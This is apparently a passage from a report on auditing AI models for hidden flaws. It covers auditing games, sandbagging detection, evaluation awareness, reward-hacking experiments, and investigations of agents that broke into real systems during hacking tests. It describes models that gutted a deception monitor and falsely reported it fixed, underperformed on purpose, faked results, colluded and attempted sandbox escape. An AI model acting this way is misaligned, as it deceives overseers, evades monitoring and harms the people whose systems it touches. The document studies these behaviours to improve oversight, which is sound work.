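One experiment used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. In one test, one of these three was asked to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing. The model emptied the lists of patterns that the service used to detect deception, then reported that the service was fixed.

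An automated program tested the models in simulated conversations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. It could read the models' private reasoning and write the beginnings of their answers. Sam Bowman, one of the paper's authors, then had two hours to judge the results, as he does in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three sabotaging models and below 50 per cent for the other two.

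The automated program's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The program had nearly always marked the other two models' incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed some minor misbehaviour, hid those marks. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Detecting those two models took two hours of a skilled person's time and no extra access.

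If he had prompted one of the saboteurs differently, it would have written that it planned to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors" into Anthropic's work. He missed this, but he had enough evidence without it.

The case was easy for several reasons. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and all of them sometimes did things that could not be honest mistakes. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. If a saboteur only did slightly worse work than it could, no single transcript would prove sabotage. Auditors would have to compare averages over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues say their automated program does not do well.

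The test was harder than a real audit in one respect. Even the two honest models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic had released, so the saboteurs stood out less. All three saboteurs would have been obvious from their scores alone if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

The auditor needed to know how Anthropic's staff use the model, but did not need access to its weights or activations. On most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs behaved much like the honest models. An outside tester without realistic examples of internal work would probably have had a much harder time, however many runs they paid for.

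### Models that underperform on purpose

In the hardest of these games, a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model succeeded, the elicitation described in the previous section would fail, because the auditor would mistake the low score for the limit of the model's ability.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set two teams of three or four people from the UK AI Security Institute against each other. The first team prepared five models for the second to audit. Two of them underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the other three had no such flaw. A referee could use the password to confirm that these two models had the ability. The first team could also give any of its models harmless oddities to confuse the auditors.

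The second team had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests, without knowing how many underperforming models there were. After a trial game with simple models, it had two attempts at a harder set.

| Round | What the auditors could do | Person-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, five simple models | Read test transcripts; try different prompts | 40 | Mostly right, but missed one underperformer |
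| Final game, phase one, five harder models | The same, plus examine activations | 160 | 1 of 5 right |
| Final game, phase two, same five models | Fine-tune the models as well | 80 | 2 of 5 right |

In phase one, the auditors caught one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three honest models, so they classified one model in five correctly. They would have classified three correctly by calling every model honest without examining any. At $150 an hour, those 160 hours would cost $24,000.

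Black-box methods caused most of the auditors' errors. The underperforming models' transcripts contained no obvious clues, while the honest models' oddities looked suspicious. Reading more transcripts would probably have led the auditors to wrongly accuse more honest models.

White-box access helped somewhat. The auditors used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to detect the pattern that goes with false statements. The probes correctly pointed to one underperformer on many of the tests. But the harmless oddities also set them off, and the auditors had trouble deciding how high a reading should count as an alarm, so they could not tell the good evidence from the bad.

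Fine-tuning was the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of every underperformer, and in phase two fine-tuning exposed the underperformer that the auditors had missed. But honest models also improved sometimes, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

That hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what a model can do. She can fine-tune the model and record the higher score without settling whether the lower one was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models this way as a precaution. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a model that underperforms on purpose may be deceptive in other ways, so auditors would still like to know whether a low score was deliberate. It adds that outside testers often can't fine-tune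 a model, and that it may be impossible to write a perfect worked example for open-ended tasks.

The method was also less effective when the examples came from a different test. A model that underperformed only on certain tests could improve on the examples and still hold back on the tests the auditor cared about. The auditor therefore has to fine-tune the model on the skill she is worried about, so again she must already have thought of it.

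### Access, skill and time

These games give some support to Casper and colleagues, because in two of them a black-box auditor could not have used the decisive method. But other things changed along with access in every game, so none of them isolates its effect.

In the sandbagging game, the same people had more access in phase two than in phase one, but by then they had also spent 160 hours with the models. Nobody had told them their first result, so they were not correcting known mistakes, though they may have understood the models better. In Anthropic's game, different teams had different access, and they presumably also differed in skill and luck. Time spent explains little of the difference in results between the games. One researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes, while a team with 160 person-hours did worse than guessing. Most of that gap is probably due to the difficulty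 of the models, since the team that made the sandbagging models was actively trying to defeat the auditors.

A proper experiment would give many equally skilled teams the same model and the same number of hours, and assign their level of access at random. Suppose that three-quarters of the teams with deep access would succeed, and a quarter of the others. The experiment would then need about 15 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If each team worked for 160 person-hours at $150 an hour, the labour alone would cost $720,000. These success rates and prices are invented, but the experiment would still be expensive with more realistic ones. The teams could not be tested again on the same model, because they would know the answer.

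Researchers have begun to use automated investigators instead. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried one on 56 models with planted flaws, and it did best with black-box tools. This counts against the view that deeper access always finds more, although an auditor can also fail to use good evidence.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to flaws that nobody planted. Fine-tuning a model to have one specific flaw changes a small and fairly readable part of it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note. A flaw that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. On the other hand, researchers who plant a flaw can train the model directly to conceal it. Taylor and colleagues think this may have made their underperformers harder to catch than ones that arise by accident, because the models didn't need to reason about holding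 back and so left no written trace of it. The success rates from these games could therefore be too high or too low as estimates for a real audit.

### When the model knows it is a test

All these games leave out evaluation awareness, a problem that auditors of current models meet constantly. It can make a sample of outputs unrepresentative, however large the sample is. A model may mention in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, or it may recognise the test without writing anything about it.

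Awareness does no harm to an audit unless the model also behaves differently because of it. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate *q* when it takes a situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the auditor will measure:

**observed rate = (1 − a) × q**

If *q* is 1 per cent and the model never recognises a test, about 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the observed rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the auditor needs about 3,000 runs for the same chance. If it recognises every test, the auditor will not see the behaviour in any number of runs.

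Because of this problem, developers can no longer rely on some of their tests. Anthropic used to publish results from three families of contrived scenarios that tempted a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a financial crime. It withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage Willison quotes from the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

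Before Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026, the UK institute tested whether it would undermine AI safety research while working as a research assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces the findings. The testers had worked to make the situations realistic, and Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of cases. In a second version, where the model had to continue a record in which it had already begun to undermine the research, the figure was 2.8 per cent.

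However, when the testers gave Opus 5 a piece of real usage data and an artificial copy and asked which was real, it chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72 per cent, and three other Claude models scored between 84 and 88 per cent. These figures don't measure how often the models notice a test without being asked, but they do mean that the low rate of spoken suspicion doesn't prove low awareness.

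In the institute's main result, Opus 5 actively continued to undermine the research in 2 of 1,482 samples, against 13.6 per cent for Mythos 5. That is enough samples to distinguish the two models in this test, but the institute says it can't be confident that the result represents real use, because Opus 5 may have recognised the tests and changed its behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers tried to measure the effect by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations associated with being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes their finding that this led to "modest increases" in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. They concluded that their ordinary tests might understate how readily the model would help with misuse. They also offered an innocent explanation, that the model may spot suspicious requests partly by wondering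 whether they are tests, and would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to check. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behaviour, but called evaluation awareness and the model's habit of reasoning about its grades "trends worth watching".

White-box access can show auditors things that running the model more times would not. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short verbal descriptions. While checking expense claims in one task, the model found that two rules covered the same receipt, so applying both would count it twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and left out the overlap.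 An auditor who saw only that report would probably have recorded an ordinary mistake.

The example doesn't show how common such hidden reasoning is, because the researchers mostly examined an early version of the model and chose transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged. The descriptions also come from a trained tool that may be wrong. Unlike the on-and-off experiment with the chocolate recipes, they can't show that the thought caused the omission.

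Anthropic used a lighter method, reading transcripts, to check whether Opus 5 was underperforming on tests of dangerous skills. An automated grader reviewed a sample of 850 transcripts and found 18 that looked at all suspicious. Anthropic found no clear sandbagging, but this is limited evidence because reading transcripts failed in the UK institute's game. The evidence is stronger for Opus 5 than it would have been for the institute's models, because Opus 5 does much of its reasoning in writing.

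In 16 of the 18 flagged transcripts, the model found a way to score more points but did not use it, usually because it classed it as cheating. An auditor who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model was slightly less capable.

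## How auditors trace a failure to its cause, and why it takes longer

An auditor who has found a fault can count how often it occurs, but to identify its cause, she has to show that the fault would be rarer if one thing about the model or its surroundings were different. She therefore has to compare two rates, which takes many more runs than observing the fault once.

In the billing example, the agent faked 3 per cent of its reports, so 99 runs gave a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fake. Now suppose that a change to the instructions halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, at the usual 5 per cent standard of statistical significance, the auditors need roughly this many runs with each set of instructions:

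**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For rates of 3 and 1.5 per cent, *n* is about 1,530, so the comparison takes about 3,060 runs in total. If the auditors first pick out jobs on which the agent fakes 40 per cent of its reports, they can detect a halving of that rate with about 80 runs per set of instructions. Auditors therefore spend much of their early work finding the circumstances in which the model fails often.

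### The steps and what they need

No standard sets out the procedure, but a full investigation would follow roughly the eight steps below. The table applies them to the billing agent and divides the earlier illustrative budget of four people for 16 weeks among them. This split is a guess.

| Step | Access | Auditors' time | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Black-box, to the same model version and scaffold | 4 person-weeks | 1,000 runs |
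| Describe the conditions in which it happens | Grey-box, because reasoning text helps | 6 person-weeks | Little, since the auditors reread the same runs |
| List rival causes | Conversations with the developer's staff | 2 person-weeks | None |
| Search logs and training records | Outside-the-box | 20 person-weeks | A lot if an AI model has to read the logs |
| Compare earlier versions of the model | Stored checkpoints | 6 person-weeks | 1,000 runs per version, which the budget left out |
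| Change one suspected cause | Control over the instructions and scaffold | 6 person-weeks | 3,000 runs |
| Retrain without the suspected cause | White-box, with the training code and reward signal | 12 person-weeks | 10,000 processor-hours |
| Check the fix | The repaired model, with old and new jobs | 8 person-weeks | 1,000 runs |

Auditors may be unable to reproduce a failure if the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Even with the original model, a test differs from the situation in which the failure occurred. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so auditors who reproduce a failure only in a test may overestimate how common it is.

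It helps to list possible causes before testing any of them, because the obvious one may be only part of the answer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's later analysis, lists several causes. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and in one case a real website had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic also thought that the model's recklessness and its tendency to explain away evidence against its first assumption might have contributed. Fixing only the network settings would have left both tendencies in place.

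Searching the records can be the largest job. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the three break-ins by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring about this particular failure, but Claude was judging the conduct of other Claude models, and the scan would miss misbehaviour that didn't involve the internet.

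Earlier versions of the model can help auditors find when a failure began. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI counts signs of misbehaviour at successive steps, partly to investigate how training contributes to it. If the billing agent never faked a report at one checkpoint and often did at the next, the auditors could examine the training it received in between. But developers usually change several things at once, so the timing alone does not identify the cause.

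Auditors get stronger evidence of a cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra put up needless obstacles and abandoned working solutions when it worked on AI safety research. They built matching coding tasks, with instructions that presented the work either as safety research or as making models more capable. According to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden marking items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as making models more capable. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

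The tasks otherwise matched, so the description probably caused the gap, but the experiment doesn't explain why. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model may find such tasks dubious and not want to refuse openly. A developer would need to know which explanation is right before choosing a fix.

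The last step is to check that a fix has removed the cause, not just the visible symptom. If a developer penalises every fake report that its monitor catches, the agent may stop faking, or it may learn to produce fakes that the monitor misses. The monitor catches fewer fakes in either case. METR has since published a proposal for analysing a developer's internal incidents, which includes asking whether training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour.

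Few of these steps can run at the same time. The auditors cannot decide what to change until they have a list of suspected causes, and if their best guess is wrong, they have to go back to the records.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

A developer can sometimes name a likely cause quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and on 2 May published an account of the causes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

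The update had scored well on standard test sets, and the small share of users OpenAI had given it to seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers who had tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the scores and the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

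OpenAI attributes much of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The same update made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

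The older version that OpenAI restored had been less sycophantic, so something in the update must have caused the difference, but this comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. To separate the effects of three changes completely, OpenAI would have had to train eight versions, one for each combination. Its account doesn't describe doing this, so the explanation is a well-informed judgement rather than an experimental result.

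OpenAI could reach that judgement in a week because its own staff had made the changes and had all the records. An outside auditor with black-box access could have measured the flattery, probably quite cheaply, but could not have known about the new reward signal. A surface test for sycophancy might well have stopped the release. Finding the cause mattered because the same kind of signal could distort later models in ways that a sycophancy test would miss.

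### Producing the failure on purpose

Researchers can test whether a kind of training can cause a failure by training a model that way. Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program report success before its tests have run. Developers already knew that models learn such tricks. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that learns them also starts to misbehave in ways that nobody has rewarded.

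The researchers took a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then gave it reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew were open to these tricks. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, its scores rose sharply on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and cooperation with fictional criminals.

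In one of these tests, the researchers asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning contained plans to feign good behaviour. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats that resembled the training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so it would probably have passed a surface audit based on chats.

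The researchers also changed one line of the reinforcement learning instructions to present the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. So most of the other misbehaviour depended on both the cheating and whether the training presented it as forbidden.

This is much stronger causal evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-4o, because the researchers chose what to change and measured the effect. But they had taught the model the tricks in advance and chosen tasks where the tricks worked, so the effect may be a different size in an ordinary training run. The experiment showed that reward hacking can cause broad misbehaviour, but not that it had caused any particular incident.

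In 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment that was closer to its ordinary training. ITmedia reports that the company trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had exploited the reward or could have done so. An environment is a set of tasks and the software that runs and scores them. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape from its sandbox, attack internal and outside systems, and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. A copy trained for just as long on 80 environments whose rewards could not be exploited would be an even better comparison, because it would separate the effect of reward hacking from that of extra training.

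Anthropic had taken precautions before it published this result. In February 2026 it saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and went back to a version from three days earlier. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. It found hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10 per cent of the environments. According to ITmedia, Anthropic does not think reward hacking is the only cause of misbehaviour, and expects that other causes could produce different failures.

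### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an unusually well documented attempt by outsiders to explain a real failure at a developer. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August and published their findings on 26 August.

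OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when the attack began. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The visit was originally planned for two days, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. This sample was useful for studying what the attackers did but poor for estimating how many agents held back. The team pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited it back twice. By the third visit, the team had 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler test, whether the agent had used the main message board. After removing the overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, together with more than 70,000 messages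 and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

To check how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They estimated from this that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They also found that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, because agents had experimented with altering them. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious trials, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

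Three people could not read all this material, because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 300 tokens a minute, one person would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to read a transcript of 3 million tokens, and about a century to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, using an estimated $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free. Their own 18 days of labour, excluding the writing, would cost about $22,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. Labour was thus a small share of the cost, whereas it made up more than half of the billing budget.

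Sol's analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand and think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

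The transcripts suggested that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored. The investigators therefore corrected the explanation in July news reports, which had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed that a second check would disqualify answers obtained in an unintended way, so they looked for information about the scoring. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but many joined because they wanted to help the other agents.

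The test itself probably contributed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. This fits AISI's view, mentioned earlier, that nearly impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking. Running the same agents on solvable tasks only would show whether they still cheated, but OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model after the attack, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not test their explanation of the agents' reasoning on the model that mattered most.

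They also could not look for the cause in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had sometimes practised working together, which might explain why they followed each other's requests so readily. The agreed scope did not cover this possibility, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI also removed some details about how the research model was trained and used. By this report's definitions, the audit examined one incident in depth but completed only half of a root-cause audit.

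### How independent was it?

Critics objected that the team was too small, the scope was too narrow, and OpenAI had set most of the terms. OpenAI chose the period covered, which left out earlier activity and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the published version and decide whether METR would get access next time. Some critics said that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. Several thought it unwise to use Sol, one of the models under suspicion, as the main reader, because the investigation would fail if the models really were covering for each other.

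METR had answered part of this in its report. It took no payment apart from the free credits and had agreed with OpenAI in advance that it could publish the scope and terms. METR stood by its conclusions and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to them. OpenAI also deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, because each visit gave them more data and led them to revise their findings.

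However, METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The critics seem right that OpenAI had too much control over which questions the team could ask. Their objection is weaker against the answers the team did give, several of which embarrassed OpenAI. The report is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

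### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

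| What METR proposed | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data, to see how often similar incidents had occurred | None, because training was out of scope |
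| If possible, ablation: retraining without part of the data | None, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site over about two and a half weeks |

Other investigations have had more time for a narrower question. METR's *Updates* page lists an exercise published in October 2026, in which two people spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They spent about twice as many person-days on this one safeguard as the Hugging Face team spent on site.

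METR has also run audits that cover several companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report in May. METR examined whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

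According to The Decoder, the report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such a list helps investigators see patterns and choose which cases to study further, but it does not show how each incident originated in training.

The companies couldn't veto the report, which METR regards as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw without public mention until they approved the use of their confidential information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main assessment. Letting companies withdraw unnoticed is likely to attract more of them, but the ones with the most to hide may drop out.

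METR lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and in November it published two assessments of Anthropic based on extensive private data. These examined how far AI was speeding up AI research rather than the cause of a failure, but they ran into similar difficulties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose the removal, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

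The companion assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning behind such judgements on trust.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a much lighter review from October, relied entirely on one internal Anthropic document. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The assessors with deeper access learned more, but readers could see less of what they learned.

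METR's next incident investigation may get closer to the causes. Anthropic has engaged METR to study the four break-ins by Claude models. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that METR will see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. This access would let METR examine whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

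### Why causes are a matter of degree

Even with complete access, auditors may not find a single cause. Suppose the billing agent fakes its reports at these invented rates:

| | Agent may report that it couldn't finish | Agent must not return until everything passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Scaffold shows all output** | 0% | 1% |
| **Scaffold cuts off long output** | 1% | 10% |

The original agent has both problems, the scaffold and the instruction, and fakes 10 per cent of its reports. Removing either one lowers the rate to 1 per cent, so an auditor could say that the scaffold accounts for 90 per cent of the faking, or that the instruction does. Both statements are correct, but the shares add up to 180 per cent because most of the faking occurs only when both problems are present. An auditor who tested only one of them would find a good fix but miss the other problem's part in the faking.

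In this example the auditors can test all four combinations with some extra runs. They can rarely do the same for causes in training. Nobody seems to have rerun the whole training of a frontier model for this purpose. Researchers instead retrain from a saved checkpoint, or fine-tune a smaller or unfinished model. If they start from a checkpoint made in March, they can test changes to what the model learned after March, but not before. Two training runs with the same settings can also produce models that behave somewhat differently, so a small difference between one retrained model and the original may be due to chance.

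Auditors can still report something useful if they state the comparison they made. For example, they might report that, on 50 named jobs, changing the instruction while keeping the same scaffold reduced faking from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Another team can check that. If the auditors reported only that the instruction caused the faking, the developer would have no reason to repair the scaffold.

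## Whether automated auditors make deep audits cheap

Expert labour made up more than half of the illustrative bill for root-cause work, so audits might become much cheaper if AI models did the investigating. An automated auditor is a model that investigates another model, called the target. Researchers give it tools, such as chat access to the target or a search engine for the training data, and limit how long it may work. The auditor guesses what might be wrong, tests the guess, revises it and writes a report. If the target is a planted-flaw model, a grader compares the report with the known flaw.

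An automated auditor, unlike a human team, can start each audit with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can test whether a tool helps by running the auditor many times with it and many times without it.

### One investigator or many

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three automated auditors. Anthropic tested one of them, the investigator, on the chatbot with a hidden objective that four human teams had audited earlier. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. Under conditions that Anthropic calls realistic, it found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

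*When AI Snitches*, a summary by Maxim AI, which sells AI testing tools, gives 10 to 13 per cent for single investigators and 42 per cent for the combined version. The two ends of the "10 to 42 per cent" range therefore come from different set-ups.

Boyer (2025), in notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, adds that each investigation took three to eight hours and that the combining agent started with ten reports chosen at random. If ten investigators each had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 75 per cent of the time, but the combined version succeeded only 42 per cent of the time. Either the investigators tended to fail together, or the combining agent sometimes had a correct report and did not identify it as correct.

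Boyer also records a top rate of 44 per cent, but notes that the investigator did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of training. Someone auditing a real model usually doesn't know which stage to search, so 13 per cent is probably the fairer figure for a single investigator. Even that may be too high for an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the investigator. All three human teams with access to the training data succeeded.

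The other two agents had easier tasks. The evaluation agent receives a written description of a behaviour and builds a test of how often it occurs. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to bring out worrying behaviour, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to Boyer, it tried 255 starting instructions twice each and kept the 60 most worrying conversations.

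Boyer reports that the evaluation agent and the investigator both failed on a model that hard-coded test answers, meaning that it wrote programs that produce the expected results without doing the work. The billing agent does something very similar when it fakes its reports.

### Petri, Bloom and AuditBench

Petri is an open-source tool that does the same kind of work as the red-teaming agent. A researcher writes a starting instruction, such as to test whether an agent lies about test results when the user is in a hurry. An auditor model then invents the scenario, plays the user over several turns and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. This saves a lot of money because nobody has to build real software, such as a billing program, but the made-up results may help the target recognise a test. Bloom, a companion tool, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth, according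 to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper that proposes extending such tools.

What Petri finds depends on its starting instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri with its default instructions on AuditBench, their collection of 56 models with planted flaws. Most of the default instructions concern opportunities for sabotage, while the planted flaws included flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation.

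The collection has 14 such behaviours. The researchers trained each one into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. Before this concealment training, models trained on made-up documents admitted to the behaviour on about 51 per cent of prompts. The more effective concealment method cut the rate to about 2 per cent.

Their investigator keeps a log and a list of suspected behaviours, then submits up to ten candidates. It succeeds if another model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools on each of the 56 models, 16 times each, for a total of 11,648 investigations, which is more than any human team could do.

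The investigator succeeded about 37 per cent of the time with chat alone and more than half the time with either of the two best tools. Both tools use a helper model to write many varied prompts. One of the planted-flaw models praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally, so an investigator who never mentioned Anthropic saw nothing odd. One of the best tools prompted this model to write users' messages, and some of them began by introducing the user as an Anthropic researcher. When the tool sent those messages back, the model responded with praise.

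White-box tools did worse on average but were sometimes decisive. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, investigators without special tools never found the behaviour, while those with a tool that answers questions about a model's activations found it 88 per cent of the time.

Tools that worked well on their own often did little to help investigators. Investigators tended to use an effective tool five to ten times and then go back to chatting. They also followed false leads or mistook the planted behaviour for an incidental quirk.

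AuditBench tests whether an investigator can find a behaviour, which is easier than explaining it. An investigator can succeed by reporting that a model flatters its users, without learning what in its training caused the flattery. The success rates above 50 per cent therefore don't show that newer investigators improved on the 42 per cent success rate of July 2025, when the investigator had to identify the underlying cause.

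### Searching for behaviour nobody has listed

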